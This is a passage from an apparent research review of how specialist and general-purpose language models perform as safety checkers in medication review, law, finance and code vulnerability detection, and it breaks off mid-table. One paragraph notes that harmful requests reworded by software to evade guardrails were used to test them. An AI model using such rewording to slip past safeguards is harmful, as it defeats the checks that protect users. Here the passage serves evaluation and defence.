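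The result is also in dispute. Spichak (*Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their relevant interests. One reviewer of the first version wrote that fundamental flaws undermined its conclusions (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Reviewers also objected that the benchmark answers could have been in the general-purpose models' training data. In response, the researchers added the doctors' real questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most compelling part of the study.

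Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users, without knowing which system wrote each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21 points. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

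OpenEvidence ran this survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of those it contacted completed it. In each study, the kind of system that did better was also the kind whose users had supplied the questions. The source of the questions can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because they also disagree on HealthBench questions. AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the first study and physicians graded them in the second, and Feng and colleagues found that AI judges often rank systems differently from physicians. Neither study provides a matched pair, and both tested how well the systems answer questions, not how well they check.

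### Real medication reviews in the NHS

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, went through a checker's mistakes one by one to learn why it failed. The checker was gpt-oss 120B, a general-purpose model that was also one of Ghafouri's judges. It did medication reviews, which check whether everything a patient takes is still safe and suitable. It received each patient's coded history in date order, without free-text notes or a drug reference, and had to list any safety issues and propose what to do about them.

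The records covered 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in the north-west of England. From a test set of 200,000, the team selected 300 patients in three groups of 100:

- **Known risks:** patients who met a prescribing safety indicator, a fixed rule for a recognised danger such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a stomach ulcer.
- **Similar patients:** people who met no indicator but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their GP.
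- **Other patients:** people who met no indicator, chosen so that the system had flagged half of them and passed the other half.

The team excluded 23 patients, mostly because of poor data, which left 277. An experienced clinician then judged each of the system's reviews.

| Clinician's view | System's output | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Problem present (206) | Flagged the patient | 206 |
| | Also identified every issue correctly | 121 |
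| | Also proposed the right intervention | 71 |
| No problem (71) | Passed the patient | 59 |
| | Flagged the patient | 12 |

The system's sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 83.1%, but its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). A test that counted only flags would have missed most of the 147 failures.

The perfect sensitivity is probably inflated, because the clinician could see the system's output while judging each patient and probably leaned towards agreeing with it. When the team ran the system again, it flagged 37% of the patients it had passed the first time. The clinician had agreed with the first run's flags for 95.7% of patients, but the team estimated that a new run would match the clinician's verdicts for only 87.8%.

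### Six contextual errors for every factual one

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Withholding a specialist's drug without asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline that doesn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines in a frail 80-year-old |
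| Misunderstanding how UK healthcare works | 30 | Mistaking two tablets that make up one dose for a duplicate |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Mistaking a heart medicine for an opioid |
| Choosing an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | Stopping a drug at once that needs gradual reduction |

Factual errors caused 25 of these failures. The other four causes, which the team calls contextual, account for 153, about six times as many.

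The system reported a duplicate prescription for a 56-year-old woman who took ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as one 2.5 mg tablet and one 1.25 mg tablet. It recommended stopping the smaller tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The system's instructions explained that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose, so it had the relevant fact and only needed to add two numbers. More training in pharmacology wouldn't obviously have helped.

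The frail 80-year-old had coronary heart disease, heart failure and kidney disease. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart medicines. The system treated each as an omission and recommended restarting all four. For someone so frail, comfort may matter more than preventing a future heart attack, though the advice might have been good for a younger patient. Here too, the system had instructions to consider frailty and not to intervene over preventive medicines in very frail patients.

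These examples suggest that the model needed practice in applying what it knew. The LingSante MedGuard Team's training in separate checking skills, such as repeating a calculation, is closer to that kind of practice than exam questions are. The system also did worse with more complicated patients. Its average score, based on the clinician's judgments, was 0.83 out of 1 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

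### How far the ratio can be trusted

The instructions may have caused some of the contextual failures by pushing the system to act too early, since they demanded a specific action and didn't accept a bare referral to a specialist. But even excluding all 51 failures where the system acted too early, contextual errors outnumber factual ones by 102 to 25. The missing free-text notes may also have contributed, because they are often the only record of a patient's wishes or a doctor's reasons, which a model can't learn from medical training.

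The ratio depends even more on what counts as knowledge. Normand and colleagues themselves describe the misunderstandings of UK healthcare as a gap in the model's knowledge. Nine of the failures under "too little information" were risks the system didn't recognise, such as methotrexate prescribed without the folic acid it requires. In another four, the system abruptly stopped a drug that should be reduced gradually. Counting all of these as missing knowledge raises the total from 25 to 68 of the 178 failures, or 38%. That is probably too high, since it includes the ramipril case, but "six to one" relies on the narrowest count of missing knowledge.

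All of these failures came from a general-purpose model. They suggest that medical fine-tuning would leave most of the problem unsolved, but they don't show it. The team did run MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B on the same patients and scored them automatically, without classifying their mistakes:

| Model | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.334 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.239 |
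| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 |

MedGemma did better than Gemma, as it had on clinical notes. Its lead of 0.043 is about 1.9 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so chance could explain it. The lead is about a sixth of the gap between Gemma and gpt-oss 120B. That gap may be exaggerated, because the answer key came from the clinician's comments on gpt-oss 120B's reviews, but this shouldn't bias the comparison between Gemma and MedGemma.

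### From knowing to acting

A model can do very well in medical exams and still make poor clinical decisions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on decisions about cancer treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest exam score in the *Nature Medicine* study, came last. Of the 1,586 decisions based on US cancer guidelines, it got 15.8% right, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 37.2%.

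Gemini often committed to a decision too early, which was also the most common failure in the NHS study. The right answer for about 84% of the guideline decisions was to ask for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 made an unsafe or premature commitment on about 21% of the guideline decisions, while the other seven models did so on 4% to 8%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the "knowledge-to-action gap", the share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentions the correct next step but its final answer doesn't adopt it. For example, the reasoning might include the fact that a genetic test result determines which drug suits the patient, while the final answer lists several treatments without choosing one. The gap ranged from 3.1% to 9.1%. Similarly, Ghafouri's judges sometimes detected a contradiction but still answered "safe".

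In only a small share of the failures did the correct step appear in the model's reasoning. Qwen 3.6-Plus had the highest rate of such failures, at 9.1% of cases, but it failed on almost 70% of cases overall, so they make up about 13% of its failures. In the rest, the correct step didn't appear in its reasoning, so it's unclear whether the model had the relevant knowledge.

All the models failed on the same 35.7% of the guideline decisions. That share rose to 77% for the hardest decisions, in which the patient had to move to a different section of the same guideline, and was only 22% for choices between treatment options at one point in a guideline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgment about which pathway applies, not clinical knowledge. But a model could also fail because it doesn't know how a particular guideline divides patients between its sections, which would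 be a gap in knowledge. The study tested no medical models, so it can't show whether they have the same difficulty.

### Recognising a guideline and following it

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included two medical models in a similar test. The researchers extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 clinical guidelines and had a language model write a conversation between a clinician and a patient around each one. In the detection task, the clinician applies the recommendation and the model under test has to identify it. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model has to write the clinician's reply. A language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed substantially with those of human clinicians.

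| Model | Type | Detected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General-purpose | 79.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 89.6% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Medical | 71.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | General-purpose | 84.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 82.7% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | General-purpose | 72.0% | 37.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Medical | 77.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | General-purpose | 79.4% | 21.8% |

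Every model detected more recommendations than it followed. The difference was larger for the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm or death. GPT-5, for instance, detected 86.9% of these and followed 61.3%.

A model can often identify a guideline's recommendation by reading carefully, because the recommendation is already in the conversation. Llama 3 8B detected as many recommendations as GPT-5, and it's unlikely to know as much medicine. Detection is therefore a weak test of whether a model knows the guideline, though Tan and colleagues use it as one. Some failures to follow a recommendation may come from not knowing it, and the difference between the two columns overstates how often models know what to do and don't do it.

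For a checker, detection is like judging a recorded action, and adherence is like noticing that an action is missing. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested also had much more trouble with missing actions than with recorded ones.

The medical models show no consistent advantage. Baichuan-M2 followed slightly more recommendations than Qwen3 32B but detected far fewer, while HuatuoGPT-o1 followed fewer than the smaller Qwen3 4B. Both medical models build on the older Qwen2.5, which the team didn't test, so neither comparison isolates the effect of medical training.

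### Where knowledge really is missing

Some facts are so rare, new or local that even a large model lacks them. The NHS system misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of a common heart medicine, in three patients. It implied that the tablet contained a blood thinner in one case, and identified it as a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in the third. For 11 patients, it used a threshold that contradicted UK guidelines. A checker that makes such mistakes will raise false alarms or miss real dangers, however well it reasons.

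Many new guidelines repeat older advice, which reduces the trouble they cause for models. Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o appeared to follow guidelines published after its release. Some of the recommendations, such as annual flu vaccination, had already appeared in earlier versions. But in one case the new guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for a rare eye cancer, and GPT-4o mentioned only "immunotherapy". A checker would need to know the drug by name, but the scoring model accepted the general answer, so the benchmark may miss some gaps of this kind.

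Models also struggle with less prominent sources. Four models, including both medical ones, couldn't name any guideline from a small European society for digestive disorders when shown its recommendations. A hospital's own protocols are harder still, because no public training data contains them. Medical fine-tuning helps with these gaps only if the training text includes the missing facts, and exam questions seldom cover local rules or brand names.

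A drug reference that the checker can consult may be a better remedy. Normand and colleagues suggest automatically looking up what each product contains, which would address errors like the one about Monomil XL. A hospital can also update a reference overnight, whereas the models Davidson and colleagues retrained on changed facts kept confirming the old facts.

The argument for teaching medical knowledge through fine-tuning is strongest for small models, because they start with less of it. Sellergren and colleagues cite an outside test on the hardest questions in MedHallu, the benchmark of plausible false answers. MedGemma 4B scored 0.50 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.09 for Gemma 3 4B. The task is close to checking, but each case involves judging a single answer rather than a patient's whole record.

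## Does the pattern hold in law, finance and software?

The pattern holds only partly in law, finance and software. Training on labelled violations improves checkers in these fields too, and in software it brings larger gains than training on code does. But most of the gain in software disappears when a model has to tell a vulnerable function from its corrected version. There is much less evidence on violations that span several clauses, accounts or functions, and only the software evidence weakly suggests that the gains are smaller for such violations.

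### Financial and legal requests

ExpGuard, the guardrail that Choi and colleagues trained for finance, medicine and law, beats the general guardrail WildGuard in all three fields. These are the F1 scores for finance and law:

| Field | Requests (ExpGuard / WildGuard) | Responses (ExpGuard / WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 94.1 / 84.8 | 96.7 / 82.4 |
| Law | 94.6 / 88.0 | 92.4 / 83.1 |

On requests, ExpGuard leads by about 9 points in finance and 7 in law, compared with 10 in medicine. On responses, it leads the next-best model, Aegis-Guard, by 4 to 5 points in finance and law. Aegis-Guard scored 91.8 in finance and 88.1 in law.

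None of these comparisons is a matched pair, because the guardrails differ in their training data and in many other ways. The closest is the comparison of ExpGuard with and without its specialised examples, but it doesn't give separate results for the three fields.

The legal examples are improper requests rather than flawed documents. In one, a user asks how to question potential jurors in a way that keeps out people with diverse viewpoints. Such questioning is a standard step in US jury trials, so a checker needs knowledge of the procedure to detect the problem, but it only has to read one request.

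Choi and colleagues also tested harmful requests that software had reworded to slip past a guardrail. On reworded requests from the three fields, ExpGuard was only marginally better than WildGuard. After training on 270 more examples of this kind, it did better than every other guardrail tested. As in medicine, labeled examples helped most with the kind of violation they covered.

### Labels that come from written policies

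A bank or law firm usually has to follow rules that someone else wrote. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, built a benchmark from such rules in eight areas, including finance, law and computer code. The labels come from the policies in four steps:

1. A software agent collects more than 150 policy documents. Those for law include rules from US state bar associations, and those for finance include a 2025 report from FINRA, which oversees US brokers.
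2. GPT-4o extracts over 1,000 specific rules and groups them into more than 400 categories of risk.
3. A language model with little safety training writes examples that break a given rule, which makes them "unsafe".
4. A model rewrites each example so that it stays on the same topic but complies with the rule, which makes it "safe".

For a rule against fabricated evidence, for instance, the unsafe example might be a request for a forged witness statement, and the safe one a question about how courts detect forgeries. A guardrail can't tell the two apart by topic alone.

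Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails. The table gives the F1 score and the share of violations caught for six of them:

| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 / 86.0% | 80.2 / 74.3% | 63.8 / 54.6% |
| WildGuard | 86.5 / 77.1% | 76.4 / 63.8% | 55.0 / 50.3% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 85.9 / 75.6% | 71.0 / 55.7% | 49.0 / 33.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 / 82.8% | 62.2 / 86.6% | 51.0 / 36.0% |
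| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 / 60.6% | 56.6 / 65.8% | 39.0 / 29.0% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.6 / 0.3% | 0.3 / 0.1% |

Llama Guard 2 caught the most legal violations of the six guardrails, but its F1 of 62.2 is below the 66.7 it would get by flagging everything, since half the examples are safe. It must have flagged most of the safe examples as well. The better guardrails made the opposite mistake. GPT-4o, for example, raised few false alarms but missed 44% of the violations.

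Microsoft's Azure Content Safety service caught almost nothing, probably because Microsoft didn't design it to detect this kind of violation. A guardrail can also be much better at detecting some kinds of violation than others. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 70% of violations in the cybersecurity part of the test, which covers subjects such as malware and phishing, but only 7.5% in the part on insecure or biased code.

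Poly-Guard contains no matched pairs, because all 19 guardrails are general ones and Kang and colleagues didn't test the models the guardrails were built from. They suggest that Granite Guardian does well in finance because IBM trained it on the kind of formal, regulated content that companies handle. This explanation would fit the medical results, but nobody has tested it by removing that content from the training data.

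Most guardrails also did better on conversations than on single requests. Kang and colleagues found this for 13 of the 14 guardrails they compared on cybersecurity and 12 of the 14 on code, with an average gain of over 5 points. This is compatible with the finding that combinations are harder. In these conversations, each turn makes the user's purpose clearer, so the guardrail has more evidence of it, whereas when two drugs interact, neither prescription contains any sign of the interaction.

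### Contradictions between clauses and between accounts

Contracts and company accounts can have problems much like drug interactions, where parts that would be acceptable alone conflict with each other. For example, one clause in a contract might give a buyer 30 days to pay, while another charges interest from day 15.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) describes a benchmark of contracts altered so that some passages contradict another part of the contract and others contradict a law. The model has to find the contradictory passage, explain the problem and, where a law is involved, name the law.

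Legal training should help a model more with detecting clauses that contradict a law than with detecting clauses that contradict each other. Any careful reader can notice that one clause gives 30 days and another gives 15, but a clause that breaks a consumer protection law looks normal to someone who doesn't know that law. To test this, researchers would need to compare matched models with and without legal training and score the two kinds of contradiction separately.

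In finance, *FinAuditing* (2025) tested 13 models on inconsistencies in real company filings, using 1,102 cases that average more than 33,000 tokens each. The models had serious trouble reasoning consistently across documents. *FinVerBench* (2026) reports that accuracy in that test fell by 60% to 90% when the models had to work with several documents arranged in a hierarchy.

*FinVerBench* changes figures in annual reports by varying amounts and tests whether models detect that the financial statements no longer agree. For instance, the year-end cash balance should be the same in the balance sheet and the cash flow statement, but a wrong figure can look plausible in either one on its own.

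The drop in accuracy shows that these checks are hard, but not whether financial training would make them easier. BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of financial text, does well on standard financial language tasks. *FinVerBench* notes that researchers still disagree about how much such results reflect reasoning rather than memory. MedGemma's exam scores were a poor guide to how well it checked agents' trajectories, so a financial model's scores on standard tasks may not reliably predict how well it audits either.

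### How fine-tuned code models came to look better than they were

Software has far more labelled violations than law or finance because developers publish fixes to their code. Each published fix for a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, provides a vulnerable version of the code and a fixed one. But for years, problems in the datasets made fine-tuning look much more effective than it was.

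Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, fine-tuned StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on the popular dataset BigVul. Its F1 was 68.3 on BigVul's test set but 3.1 on PrimeVul, a more realistic dataset they built. When they trained the model on PrimeVul instead, its F1 on PrimeVul rose to only 18.1.

Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1 even if a model is just as good at finding them. But the model also flagged only 2% of the vulnerable functions with a fixed counterpart in PrimeVul, compared with 77% in BigVul. Paired discrimination (Δ) fell from 0.33 in BigVul to almost zero in PrimeVul.

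Duplicated data was one cause of the inflated scores. In one older dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test were exact copies of functions in the training data. If a share d of the test cases are copies that the model remembers perfectly, and its sensitivity on new cases is S, the measured sensitivity is

d + (1 − d)S

With d = 0.189 and S = 0.10, this gives a score of 27%. A general-purpose model that had never seen the training data would score 10%, so fine-tuning would seem to add 17 points even if it taught the model nothing about new code.

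Incorrect labels can mislead in the same direction. BigVul labels every function that developers changed in a security fix as vulnerable, but many of the changes were incidental, and only about 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable really are. A fine-tuned model can learn what functions changed in such fixes tend to look like, and it would get an F1 of 100 if it reproduced the labels exactly. A checker that flagged all the real vulnerabilities and nothing else would be more accurate, but it would find only about 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable and get an F1 of about 40.

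Older datasets also split old and new code at random between training and testing. A model could therefore train on a fix to one function and then be tested on the same fix, made the same day, in another. PrimeVul avoids this by using the oldest code for training and the newest for testing. It also removes duplicates, and in its own manual review, 86% to 92% of its "vulnerable" labels were correct.

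Even without copies, a model may learn the wrong cues. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) notes that models can rely on cues such as a function's length, the names in it and the programmers' comments. These cues work within one dataset but may fail on code from elsewhere.

### Telling vulnerable code from its corrected version

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how much fine-tuning depends on such shortcuts. They collected about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions and combined them with unrelated safe functions in one dataset and with their corrected versions in another.

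The study includes one clear matched pair, Qwen3 8B before and after fine-tuning on labelled functions with written explanations. F1 rose from 37.9 to 67.4 against unrelated code and from 38.4 to 54.3 against corrected code, so the training seems to help a good deal on both. Instead of F1, the table gives Δ, calculated from the reported sensitivity and false-alarm rates. Each fine-tuned model was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on.

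| Model | Training | Δ, unrelated code | Δ, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | Labels and explanations | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | Labels only | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Labels only | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | Labels only | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Labels only | 0.59 | 0.11 |

Training made models much better at telling vulnerable functions from unrelated ones, but barely better at telling them from their corrected versions. After training with explanations, Qwen3 flagged 49% of vulnerable functions, up from 28%, but also 43% of corrected ones, up from 25%. Most of its F1 gain on corrected code came from flagging more functions of both kinds.

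Incorrect labels also limit how high a Δ any model could achieve. Huang and colleagues drew their functions from three datasets, and in two of them only 52% to 60% of the functions labeled vulnerable actually are. If 60% of these labels were correct overall, a perfect checker would have a Δ of about 0.6, which is still far above what the fine-tuned models achieve.

Δ also depended on the size of the correction. In a separate test, Qwen3 trained on labels alone had a Δ of 0.08 when the two versions were almost identical and 0.28 when they differed more. Changes that don't affect what a program does, such as renaming a function or adding a comment, lowered the F1 of models trained without explanations by 4 to 7 points. Models trained with explanations lost about 1 point at most, though they missed more vulnerabilities even before these changes.

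The study's most striking result should be treated with more caution. Models trained on unrelated code, without explanations, flagged about 97% of the vulnerable functions in the other dataset and 94% of the corrected versions. But Qwen3 had flagged only 84% of the vulnerable functions in its own test, even though both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions. If the researchers split each dataset into training and test sets separately, most of the vulnerable functions in the other dataset's test set would have been in the training data. The models might then have flagged the corrected versions because they closely resembled functions the models had memorised as vulnerable.

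### Does training on code help?

The DeepSeek models in the table give a rough answer. DeepSeek Coder specialises in code, while DeepSeek LLM is a general-purpose model of about the same size from the same company. With the same labelled training, the code model's Δ was higher by 0.09 against unrelated code and 0.06 against corrected code. These gains are small compared with the effect of labels on Qwen3 in the easier test. The two Qwen models performed almost equally, but they aren't a matched pair because they come from different generations.

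*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) compared five code models with general-purpose ones, again not in matched pairs, and also found no consistent advantage for the code models. They were slightly better on two tasks after fine-tuning, but with prompts alone the general-purpose models often did as well or better. DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose model, beat DeepSeek Coder V2 on every task.

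Some work reports stronger results from training on security labels. In *SecCodePRM* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the security of code had the best F1 at finding vulnerabilities in unfinished code, ahead of the much larger gpt-oss 120B. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the training. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that training small models to imitate a stronger one significantly improved their detection on datasets of real vulnerabilities. The results on corrected code suggest that any such gain may depend on what the vulnerable functions were compared with.

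### Vulnerabilities that span several functions or files

Some vulnerabilities can't be spotted by reading a single function. In one from the Linux kernel, the code needed to count how many users a piece of memory had so that it wouldn't release the memory too early, but it stored only a yes or a no. The function that set this value looked normal, and the mistake was apparent only to someone who also read the value's definition in another file.

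Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, used this and 416 other kernel vulnerabilities, each with its corrected version. When a vulnerability involved several functions, they kept them together. They fine-tuned three general-purpose models on each of five labelled datasets, producing 15 fine-tuned models. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, the untuned and fine-tuned versions are clearly matched pairs. The DeepSeek-R1 versions may not be, because the paper lists the untuned one at 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned ones at 32 billion.

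Fine-tuning mainly changed how often the models flagged code, as these results for Llama on vulnerabilities from before 2025 show:

| Training data | Vulnerable code flagged | Corrected code passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 68.2% |
| PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% |
| VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% |

The two figures in each row add up to about 100%, as they would if a checker flagged code at random. Llama passed nearly all code after training on PrimeVul and flagged nearly all of it after training on VDISC. The untuned Qwen3 4B declined to answer in most cases, and each of those counted as an error. After training it usually answered, so its measured accuracy rose by 28 to 39 points, but its answers were right only about half the time or less.

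These fine-tuned models had no real ability to detect vulnerabilities even within one function, so the test can't show whether gains shrink when a vulnerability spans several. On the older vulnerabilities, they averaged 41.7% accuracy within one function and 43.3% across several. On those from 2025, they averaged 42.0% and 41.2%, but only 17 samples involved several functions.

Poor labels may explain much of this failure. Zibaeirad and Vieira checked training examples that shared a vulnerability with their test and found that about 30% were labeled with the wrong type of flaw. Ding and colleagues found that only 24% of the vulnerable labels were correct in Devign, one of the five training sets. Zibaeirad and Vieira's study is therefore stronger evidence against training on poorly labeled data than against training on labeled data in general.

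Labels helped when they matched the task. Training on VDISC, which labels five types of flaw, raised the share of those flaws that models named correctly by 27 to 33 percentage points, but brought no gain on other types. The improvement was measured on 15 samples, so it amounts to four or five more correct answers per model.

The near-random scores are also weak evidence of how today's best models would perform. The most recent OpenAI model in the test was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, which flagged only 6% of the older vulnerabilities. Far more capable general-purpose models now exist. Zibaeirad and Vieira also gave the models no worked examples and no tools, so a model couldn't run the code or open another file to check a definition.

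Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CTX-Coder*, had more success with code that spans functions. Their dataset contains 5,781 vulnerable functions, each with 5 to 10 related functions from the same project. In a manual check of 600 examples, five doctoral students in cybersecurity agreed that 91% had correct labels. The team fine-tuned several models on the same training cases. A model had to name the right type of flaw to get credit, and the table shows F1 by the total length of the code:

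| Model | Under 150 lines | 150 to 299 lines | 300 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 | 42.0 | 35.8 |
| SecGPT 14B (security model) | 75.4 | 53.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.8 | 58.3 | 54.5 |
| CTX-Coder 10B | 84.4 | 80.2 | 59.5 |

SecGPT did slightly worse than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 at every length, even though both have 14 billion parameters and received the same training on labelled data. In a similar comparison on prescriptions, MedGemma and Qwen3 performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues don't say which model SecGPT builds on, so it is unclear whether SecGPT and Qwen2.5 are a matched pair.

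All the models did worse on longer code, but that doesn't by itself show that the benefit of training shrinks. Comparing the fine-tuned Llama with LOVA, which uses the same Llama model without fine-tuning, gives a rough estimate of that benefit. LOVA scored 23.8, 11.0 and 7.6 at the three lengths, so the fine-tuned model's lead falls from 47 points to 31 and then 28. LOVA also has its own procedure for reading code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Longer code also doesn't always mean that a flaw involves more functions.

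CTX-Coder did much better than the fine-tuned Llama, although it is built on the same model. Wang and colleagues added layers that let Llama use the related functions separately while it processes the main one. Before any labelled training, they trained these layers to reconstruct functions, using about 372,000 examples of ordinary code. Without that step, overall F1 fell from 78.1 to 42.7. Training on unlabelled code probably helped so much because the new layers learned to use the related functions, not because the model learned more about security.

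The safe functions in this dataset are random ones from the same projects, not corrected versions of the vulnerable ones. Huang and colleagues found that models do far better with random safe functions than with corrected ones, so CTX-Coder might lose much of its lead if it had to recognise a fix.

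## How much do fixed rules and human reviewers add to a model checker?

Fixed rules add a good deal when someone can state a requirement exactly and a program can read the full record. In Ghafouri's study, adding a rule-based checker to a panel of judges raised the share of planted faults caught from 87% to 97%. The medically tuned judge in that study caught fewer faults than its general-purpose counterpart. Combining rules with a model checker achieved less in a radiology study where the mistakes were the AI agents' own rather than planted, and most of the blocks were unnecessary. In two small studies, pharmacists found more prescribing errors with a model's help than alone, though in one the difference could be due to chance.

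### Rules and judges miss different faults

Ghafouri's rule-based checker compares an agent's trajectory with the health record. It checks the patient's identity, the dose, the required laboratory lookups, the values the agent reports and whether the agent placed the orders it claims to have placed. Ghafouri tested it on the same 416 faults as the six judges. Every figure in the last column below except the total is calculated from the other results.

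| Fault | Number | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of judges | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Order reported as done but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% | 100% |
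| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Laboratory or other value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% | About 80% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% | 97% |

The rules missed 120 faults, but 102 of these were wrong codes or units, and the judges caught all 102. The only faults both methods missed were misreported values, about 12 of the 60. That is about the number expected if the two methods' misses were unrelated, since the rules missed 30% of misreported values and the judges missed 65% (0.30 × 0.65 × 60 ≈ 12).

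Adding more judges helps much less. Pooling all six raised Δ from 0.81 for the best single judge to only about 0.85, because the judges tend to miss the same faults. If 5% of 10,000 trajectories were faulty, a majority vote of the judges would miss about 67 of the 500 faults, and the judges and rules together would miss about 15.

The rules scored perfectly partly because Ghafouri wrote both the rules and the faults, and a rule finds only what its author thought of. MedAgentBench's own grader also applies rules to clinical orders, but it accepted all 38 trajectories with a skipped laboratory check. Ghafouri's checker caught those 38 but has no listed check for codes. Such a check would be hard to write because each wrong code in the evaluation is a valid code for something else. The program would have to work out from the request which test or drug the clinician wanted, which language models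 do well.

Ghafouri doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the combination. The correct trajectories had all passed the rules already, so the rules can't raise a false alarm on them. The agents' unmodified runs are more informative. The rules flagged nine of the 587 that the benchmark's grader accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but hadn't looked up the laboratory result that would justify this. These rules therefore seem to add few unwanted warnings, at least on short tasks with structured data.

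### How much of a policy can rules cover?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how many safety requirements a program could enforce without a language model. They went through the policies for three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
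| Health record assistant (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Ninety-five percent of the enforceable requirements need only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five requirements, all from the health record assistant, need rules about the order of steps or where information may flow.

The medical figure is the least certain. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 draft 50 requirements, took another 38 from an automated hazard analysis, and excluded any that didn't apply to the agent's behaviour. A policy written by a hospital might contain more or fewer requirements suited to fixed rules.

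Fixed rules work poorly for requirements such as keeping a neutral tone, making no unsupported statements or judging what a user meant. Stricter wording can sometimes help. One customer service policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would then turn away people who ask for their money back in other words.

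Someone also has to write the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a method that automatically translates a written policy into enforceable rules. Hong and colleagues had written rules by hand for 23 of the 88 requirements in the same medical policy, and the automatic method covered more. But some of the necessary rules didn't follow from the policy text alone, so a hospital couldn't get a complete set just by feeding in its protocol.

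Rules in a working hospital can also raise false alarms much more often than Ghafouri's. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of reviewing 100 real inpatient records: a rule-based system that hospital staff had maintained for over 20 years, a senior pharmacist working from memory, and a language model that looks up each drug in a structured database. The counts of problems and false alarms below are calculated from the reported percentages.

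| Reviewer | Problems found (of 37) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital's rules | 25 | 23 |
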